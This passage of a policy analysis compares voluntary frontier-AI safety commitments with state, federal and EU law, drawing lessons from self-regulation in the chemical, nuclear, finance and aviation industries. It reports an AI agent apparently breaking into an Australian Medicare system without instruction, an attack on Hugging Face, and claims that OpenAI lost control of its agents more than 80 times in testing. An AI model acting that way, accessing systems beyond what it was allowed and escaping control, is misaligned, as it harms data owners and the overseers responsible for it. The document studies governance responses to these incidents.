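If the breach had qualified, the reporting deadlines would have fallen well before OpenAI's email:

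| Rule | Latest deadline, counted from 12 August | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | No, the laws were not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Uncertain |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | Probably not |

It is uncertain whether the Medicare breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. The agent ran on an internal model that may never have been on the EU market, and Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, which the known facts don't clearly show. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack. The Commission's enforcement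 powers had begun ten days before 12 August, so timing alone would not have protected OpenAI if the Medicare breach was reportable.

Australian law did little to ensure notification. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data but didn't know about the breach, and no personal information appears to have leaked. Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code bans unauthorised access to restricted data, with a penalty of up to two years in prison, but prosecutors must prove intent. That would be difficult if nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in or knew that it had. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said it would investigate whether the breach was illegal. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

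#### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under older laws, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also mentions attacks on foreign government health databases and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims have not been tested at trial.

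The unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count many violations. An injunction could matter much more because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and the state can seek one without proving that the incident met SB 53's definition. But the state sued about four months after the attack, so this kind of case can't replace a prompt warning.

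There is now some agreement that the reporting rules are too narrow. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says the state will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

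A broader definition would solve only part of the problem. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. But SB 53 and the EU code require companies to report to officials, not to victims. To protect future victims like Services Australia, legislators would also have to require the company to contact the system's owner promptly, through a channel that someone monitors.

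### The cases side by side

The entries under state law describe California unless they name another state.

| Case | Voluntary frameworks | US state law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no published assessment | OpenAI promises results for major releases, Anthropic for significantly more capable models. Google DeepMind promises tests but not publication | **Adds a duty:** a public report by release day. The Attorney General can sue at once | **Adds a duty:** evaluate the model and report to the AI Office, normally by release |
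| Threshold crossed, safeguards weak | The company judges its own safeguards | **Repeats the promise:** the Attorney General must show a broken framework or a misleading statement | **Adds a duty:** reduce the risk. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model, but has no deadline for evaluating it |
| Framework weakened a week before release | **Stricter than state law at Anthropic:** new text public by the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself 30 days; Google DeepMind sets no deadline | **Repeats the promise:** the company follows its new text and publishes it within 30 days | **Adds a duty:** the AI Office gets the text within five business days, and the duty to reduce risk doesn't change |
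| Dangerous model used only internally | **Stricter than the law at OpenAI:** halt development at Critical. **Faster than state law at Anthropic:** public analysis within 30 days for some risks. Google DeepMind must approve some uses | **Adds a duty:** confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months. Officials can't stop the use | **Unsettled** for a model that never reaches the market |
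| Break-in, victim not told for months | No promise to tell the victim | **Probably no duty for the Medicare breach.** A qualifying incident goes to the state within 15 days, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027 | **Possible duty:** report to the AI Office within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. No duty under the code to tell the victim |

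## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

American chemical companies, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and aircraft makers have all written or enforced some of their own safety rules, but the penalties for ignoring those rules have varied widely. A chemical company that neglected its industry's code in the 1990s risked little more than embarrassment in front of its peers, while a broker who ignores the rules can lose the right to do business with the public.

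In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names three obstacles to self-regulation. Bad companies may join a programme to hide among better ones (adverse selection). Members may adopt the rules on paper without following them (moral hazard). Companies that contribute nothing may still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding).

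### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical manufacturers started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required every member to take part. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much. Companies also graded their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

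King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions reports that US plants must file by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how dirty each plant was for its size and type of production:

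*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector*

Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, and in the main comparison members improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But no version of the analysis showed that joining made a company clean up faster.

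The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade. A trade association that looked only at its members' totals could have credited the programme with their reductions, even though non-members cut emissions faster without it.

Later research on pollution was also unfavourable to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents in the same period, although estimates of the difference vary more than fourfold with the statistical method. One possible reason for the better record on accidents is that an explosion costs the plant's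 owner a lot of money, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours.

From 2005 the programme required members to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give reason to doubt that audits alone change behaviour. An auditor who checks whether a company has the right procedures may approve a plant that pollutes heavily, much as an Illinois auditor could approve an AI company that follows a weak framework.

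The Responsible Care programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, it is unclear how much the programme contributed to that cut.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

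In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects plants and pays for its work with members' dues. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, studied INPO as a model for the oil industry. At the time of the commission's 2011 report, INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up their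 findings.

Once a year, INPO's president met the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, although INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer charges less for sites with top grades, and a utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. By 2011 no utility had left INPO, and the insurer could look at the grades but not keep copies. INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) says members have since authorised INPO to give the insurer full evaluation reports.

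INPO has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it, a federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects them itself and can shut them down. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC. INPO can also suspend a member, but it first pressures the chief executive and then the company's board.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the regulator. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there from December 1984, including employees asleep at work. The problems continued for more than two years, until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. TMIA, a campaign group, describes this as the only time the NRC had ordered a nuclear power plant to close. Peer pressure was much more effective once the plant was earning nothing, and in 1988 INPO helped bring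 about the dismissal of the utility's leaders.

A public regulator can fail too. In 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency shutdown order. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts that senior officials held off on issuing it, partly to protect the plant's finances. Workers later found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor vessel.

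INPO's record is good but hard to interpret. INPO reports that the median plant now runs at more than 93% of its capacity and that worker accident rates are near their lowest ever. But every utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The economists Wolak and Taylor give INPO's monitoring and incentives as one of several reasons why the nuclear industry managed risk better than finance did. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient" in his slides for a Stanford talk.

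### Brokers, investment banks and oil companies

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Demis Hassabis uses as a model for an AI standards body, gets its power to fine or expel brokers from federal law. It also writes rules for its members, inspects their records and can ban a person from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of those rules, hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and inspects FINRA itself.

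Even this arrangement has gaps. FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed his enormous fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not normally oversee. The SEC had authority over that business and also missed the fraud.

In 2004 the SEC also tried a voluntary programme, which let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission cites this case in arguing that industry self-policing "is not a substitute for government".

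The oil industry had a different problem, because the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote its safety standards, was also its main lobbyist. The institute had plenty of technical expertise, and the government adopted many of its standards as regulations. But an industry representative told the commission that the institute's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The institute also resisted a rule requiring complete safety management systems. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

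### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve technical work on its behalf. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this as a good way for industry and government to share experts. The commission had some reason to, since major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

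The 737 MAX showed what could go wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Late in development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, but some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't know this. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in October 2018 and March 2019 false readings triggered it in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

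The engineers had excellent access to the aircraft, but they worked for Boeing, which was under pressure to finish it, and the FAA relied on Boeing to report important changes. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose for this work and banned managers from interfering with them. A similar problem could arise in AI if a company changes a model after evaluators have tested it and decides for itself that the change is too small to matter.

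The US Navy separates these roles more strictly. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy made one authority responsible for approving safe designs and another for enforcing safety rules. The managers in charge of cost and schedule can choose only from approved designs. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat, but by 2011 it had not lost any submarine certified under the new system.

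### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that makes a promise to escape a threat may lose interest in keeping it once the threat has passed.

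Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked worst at the facilities with the most to improve. For AI, this suggests that a careful company's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a careless one would act under the same voluntary rules.

### How frontier AI compares

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, co-author of the Responsible Care study, says effective programmes have outside pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The industries described here suggest five more specific conditions.

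| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Brokers | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No, about 1,500 | Yes, 22 INPO members | No, more than 3,000 | Yes, but with close rivals outside any agreement |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Inspectors with access | No | Yes | Yes, by law | Some, by invitation |
| Credible sanction | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from peers, the insurer and the NRC | Fines and expulsion | Strong on paper in the EU, weak in the United States |
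| Measurable outcomes | Toxic emissions | Unplanned shutdowns, radiation doses, grades | Rule breaches, customers' losses | Few that companies measure in the same way |

An industry can regulate itself without the first condition if the law makes every firm join, as it does for brokers. In AI, only six companies signed the White House Accord, which makes agreement easier, but a developer in China or a new American company can stay outside it. INPO never faced this problem, because nobody can run a nuclear plant in the United States without a licence.

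AI companies also have less reason than nuclear utilities did to protect one another's reputations. Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades, and King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition between utilities. AI companies compete fiercely, so a rival's accident could bring them customers as well as suspicion. King and Lenox also note that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving public perception without fixing the problem. Competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking an agreement, which is another reason FINRA's legal basis matters.

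Evaluators' access to AI companies has improved, but on a small scale. INPO has about 375 staff, an operating budget of about $110 million and salaries that match the industry's. For its autumn study of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks. An AI company also has much less to lose by refusing access, since no insurer appears to require frontier developers to accept outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk wants leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models. This would resemble INPO's peer inspections, except that the companies are competitors with far more to gain from one another's secrets. OpenAI backs a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

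INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential because it thinks staff would otherwise be less frank. Anthropic has also defended its redactions, saying they protect sensitive information. Secrecy is easier to accept in nuclear power, where the NRC inspects the same plants and can act on what it finds. No American agency has comparable powers over AI models.

The EU's AI Office comes closer, but it is not publicly known to have made any of the three companies withdraw a model, so the companies can't be sure how credible the threat is. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants, among other things, agreed measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

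Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. Catastrophes are rare in nuclear power too, but all plants use the same method to count smaller events that could lead to one, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. AI companies could do the same with escapes from test environments, monitoring failures and successful attacks on their filters. They already disclose some of these, but each company decides what counts. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions.

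## Whether voluntary commitments can replace regulation

Someone who defends voluntary commitments could be making any of three claims:

- companies' promises can replace law, so legislators don't need to pass binding rules
- promises can fill in until a law arrives
- promises can supply the content of a law, which then makes them compulsory

The voluntary commitments have worked reasonably well as a stopgap. Until August 2025, none of the four laws required companies to test frontier models for severe risks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested their models and published results. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) notes that the White House called its 2023 commitments "an important first step" towards laws.

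Voluntary commitments have also given legislators a starting point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify", and SB 53 then required companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends a similar approach internationally. It supports accepting AI executives' offer to set standards jointly with governments, if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. However, a law based on existing practice may require little that companies weren't already doing.

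Replacing regulation with voluntary commitments is much harder to defend, and few frontier companies now argue for it. Anthropic's policy favours letting outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments. Its chief executive wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Yet voluntary commitments roughly take the place of regulation at the US federal level, because Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

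### The case for replacement

Companies know more about their models than any government does. They can study a model for months before release, and they employ many of the people best able to interpret the results, so a government tester may struggle to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing.

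AI companies know their own models best, which is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should accept. Drug companies also know their products best, and they still have to show a regulator their trial data.

Another argument for relying on voluntary commitments is that laws go out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. He writes that four years earlier, AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A law that required the best tests of 2022 would be useless now.

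Legislators can avoid much of this problem by putting a general duty in the law and letting an agency update the details. The EU, for example, requires companies to reduce systemic risks without naming a particular test. Agencies can be slow to make updates, but so can companies. OpenAI released Astra under a framework from April 2025.

#### Whether reputation is enough

One argument for voluntary commitments is that staff, customers and investors punish companies that behave badly. Amodei calls the positive version a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

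Competition for recruits probably spreads good practices, especially those job applicants can see from outside. But it rewards a company for looking better than its rivals, which may still leave it far from safe. If every company drops a promise to pause, a worried engineer has nowhere better to go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's idea of the "top" is "woefully inadequate". He also worries that applicants might praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

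Consumer-protection law adds some pressure on companies to keep their commitments. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* pointed out that the commitments would generate documents the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence. That helps when a company makes false claims, but not when it keeps a promise that was weak to begin with.

#### The cost of regulating early

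Rules can delay useful products and favour large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and audits. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) would limit new governance to clear market failures and cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important work. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".

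The state laws partly meet the concern about small companies by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The concern is stronger for the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that OpenAI partly supports, because it targets developers with revenue above $50 million, according to PolicyRisk. But voluntary standards can also favour large companies, particularly if those companies write them. A catastrophic AI accident could also harm people who neither make nor buy the product, and harm of this kind is the most familiar market failure.

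Waiting to legislate also carries risks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that if AI causes serious disruption, a political backlash could produce badly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. Legislators who prepare moderate rules beforehand may be less likely to pass drastic ones in a hurry.

### What two companies gain by skipping a delay

The main argument against replacing regulation with voluntary commitments is that a company can profit by breaking its promise while its rivals keep theirs. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom".

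Suppose companies A and B have each promised to spend three extra months on safety before releasing a new model. The table gives each company's profit from the release, in millions of dollars. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | B waits | B skips the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 500, B 500 | A 250, B 700 |
| **A skips the delay** | A 700, B 250 | A 400, B 400 |

A company that releases a model first takes customers from one that waits to test more. If neither waits, neither gains customers from the other, and both lose some money because their poorly tested models cause problems.

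If B waits, A makes 700 by skipping the delay or 500 by waiting. If B skips, A makes 400 by skipping or 250 by waiting. Skipping is more profitable in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both skip and make 400, although each would have made 500 if both had waited. This can happen even if both executives sincerely want the whole industry to slow down.

A penalty makes waiting more profitable if:

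*chance of detection × size of penalty > gain from skipping the delay*

A company gains $200 million by skipping if its rival waits and $150 million if its rival also skips. Both companies skip if the expected penalty is below $150 million, and both wait if it is above $200 million. Between those amounts, a company profits from skipping only if its rival waits, so probably one will skip and the other will wait.

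If there is a 50% chance that someone detects the broken promise, the penalty must exceed $400 million to make both companies wait. The next table compares this threshold with three possible fines, assuming each company has a turnover of $20 billion and a court or regulator imposes the maximum.

| Fine | Maximum | Expected fine at 50% detection | Does it make both companies wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
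| $1 million for one violation, as in California | $1 million | $0.5 million | No, not even with certain detection |
| $1 million a day for 90 days, as the FRONTIER Act might allow | $90 million | $45 million | No, not even with certain detection |
| 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU | $600 million | $300 million | Yes, if the chance of detection is above one in three |

Real cases would be more complicated. California could count several violations, and a company might fear bad publicity more than a fine. The threat of losing customers could alone deter a company from breaking a promise if doing so were likely to cost it several hundred million dollars. But under California's law, the company could first remove the three-month delay from its framework and then skip it without owing a fine.

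A regulator that can block a release does not need large fines. If it finds out in time that a developer plans to release a model early, it can stop the release, so the developer has nothing to gain by skipping the delay.

#### When companies might wait without a law

The best reply is that companies release models repeatedly, so each can punish the other later for breaking a promise. If neither company ever waits again after one breaks its promise, skipping the delay earns A an extra $200 million once, then costs it $100 million on every later release. Waiting is at least as profitable if A values profit from each release at least two-thirds as much as profit from the one before.

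Promises could therefore hold without a law if the companies are patient and can see what their rivals do. But this is harder with more companies, or if one expects its next model to automate its research and put it permanently ahead. Rivals also can't freely agree on a shared delay, because competition law may forbid it. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

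Companies sometimes wait to release a model even when releasing it sooner would probably be more profitable, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models. But counting on every company to do so would be unwise.

### Other weaknesses of a promise

A company can also rewrite its promise. Legislators can rewrite laws too, as New York's did before the RAISE Act took effect, but they have to vote in public, and companies can only lobby them. Companies would probably promise less if they couldn't change their minds, which is a good reason to put minimum safeguards into law while leaving companies free to promise more.

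Outsiders often can't see when a company breaks a promise. Anthropic itself took 11 months to discover that its biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms. A law helps only if somebody can inspect the company, and the three state laws don't give officials the power to test models. This is a stronger argument for inspections than for law in general. Inspectors also need a way to make companies act on their findings. Rubio-Licht argues that a company that fails a safety evaluation should have to fix the model or keep it off the market.

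Promises also don't bind companies that never made them, and Amodei argues that one defector is enough to endanger the public. An American law wouldn't control a developer in China either, but it could cover every developer in the United States and, if Congress wanted, foreign companies that sell their models there. For developers beyond the law's reach, Amodei would rely on export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights.

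A company can take most of the profit from a risky release while the public bears most of the risk. Liability can correct this by making the company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what the company is worth.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that skipping the delay adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $1 billion. If A is worth $100 billion, courts can take at most that much, so its expected liability is only $100 million. Skipping the delay would still be more profitable. Liability works much better for smaller accidents, which a company or its insurer can pay for.

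### Weak laws and captured regulators

The arguments against relying on voluntary commitments don't show that any particular law would be better. A legislature might write a weak law, or an industry might gain control of its regulator (regulatory capture). The three state laws clearly reflect the industry's influence, since they largely follow what the leading companies already did.

Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, carries a similar risk because industry would provide most of the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that such a body's design will determine whether it works. According to Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), a Chinese summary of that article, the body could become little more than the industry's internal certification department if Congress and the companies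 design it badly. Unlike FINRA's inspectors, its testers would also discover, and have to handle, information of value to intelligence agencies.

A powerful government regulator brings different dangers. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. These worries are sensible, since a regulator could stop a company from releasing its main product. Amodei responds by proposing that officials must follow a clearly defined process before they can block a model, so that they can't make secret or arbitrary decisions.

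A weak law is often better than none, because companies can keep their stronger voluntary promises alongside it. But it does harm if it reassures people too much or prevents states from passing stronger laws.

### What the companies want

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies. The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to make them slow down or stop.

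| Company | Main proposal | Could officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that tests frontier models | Yes |
| OpenAI | CAISI as the government's central testing body, with independent audits | Its proposal doesn't address this |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision; developers certify their own models before a major release | No general power to block |
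| Microsoft | Licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | Companies lend the government technical staff and give it partly trained models | No, Meta rejects review before release |

OpenAI used to ask for more regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States needed an agency that could license powerful AI projects and revoke those licences. Wheeler (2023) recounts in *The three challenges of AI regulation* that Microsoft's president soon supported the idea. Microsoft still had a licensing proposal, dating from 2023, when Pielemeier and colleagues made their comparison.

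#### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic wants the strictest rules of the three companies with frameworks discussed here. Amodei had already called in June for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
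2. Government agencies or testers they license must test frontier models. Officials can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Companies must give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one.
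5. The law must moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Together these would address most of the weaknesses of voluntary promises. Every company would have to comply, inspectors would have access, and officials could remove the profit from skipping a safety delay. The fifth principle is the least developed and perhaps the hardest to enforce, because a regulator would need a reliable way to measure progress across several companies.

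Amodei also opposes any law that would weaken companies' existing liability. Mowshowitz quotes him disagreeing with people who think liability alone can ensure safety, and agrees that both liability and regulation are necessary.

Anthropic seems to have become less willing to let federal law override state law. Its policy page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "surgical" pre-emption that would leave states free to regulate matters outside a federal law's specific safety functions. By November, Amodei wanted federal safety rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

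Anthropic also has the most detailed plan for keeping assessors independent, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. It includes assigning assessors to companies at random, so a company couldn't choose the one it expected to be most lenient.

#### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. In September OpenAI supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

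*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill whose duties increase with the size of the developer. Like the state laws, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but officials could change that threshold without a new act of Congress. Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents.

For the largest companies, the bill goes further than the Illinois audit. According to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would judge whether those companies' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks, as well as whether the companies follow them. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

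The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the ordinary penalty as up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce it. PolicyRisk reports fines of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges for violating an emergency order. The threat of prosecution might matter more to executives than the fine.

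The bill would also override some state laws. An earlier draft would have done so for three years, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

#### Google's two proposals

In addition to Hassabis's proposal, Google has proposed a new supervisory body called FARO. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, the developer itself would certify the model to FARO, and established audit firms would check companies every year. At first the auditors would mostly check whether a company had followed its own process, much as in Illinois.

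Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, says the debate is framed as a false choice between overregulation and no rules, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AI-regulering VS*. Google's plan falls between those extremes, but it leaves most of the initial assessment of a model's safety to the developer.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also set up their own standards body before any law requires one. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and then planned an authority modelled on FINRA. It could be a useful stopgap, but without legal powers it couldn't force a company out of the AI business.

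### The Trump administration and its critics

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary agreements. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but his administration negotiated the White House Accord and set up voluntary government testing.

The Cato Institute's writers are fairly comfortable with voluntary commitments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the companies' voluntary agreement with the White House a positive step towards self-regulation, though he says it leaves questions open. But in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, he argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the growing collection of state rules.

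Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution thinks the Trump administration is leaving too much to the companies. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that they can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He argues more broadly in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself."

After the Hugging Face attack became public in July, some members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power could limit the damage from an accident, but only if officials learn of the danger quickly and the company still controls the model.

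### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to make AI a top priority. In the current Congress, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends will expire, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

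Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects a veto and thinks a bipartisan approach is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

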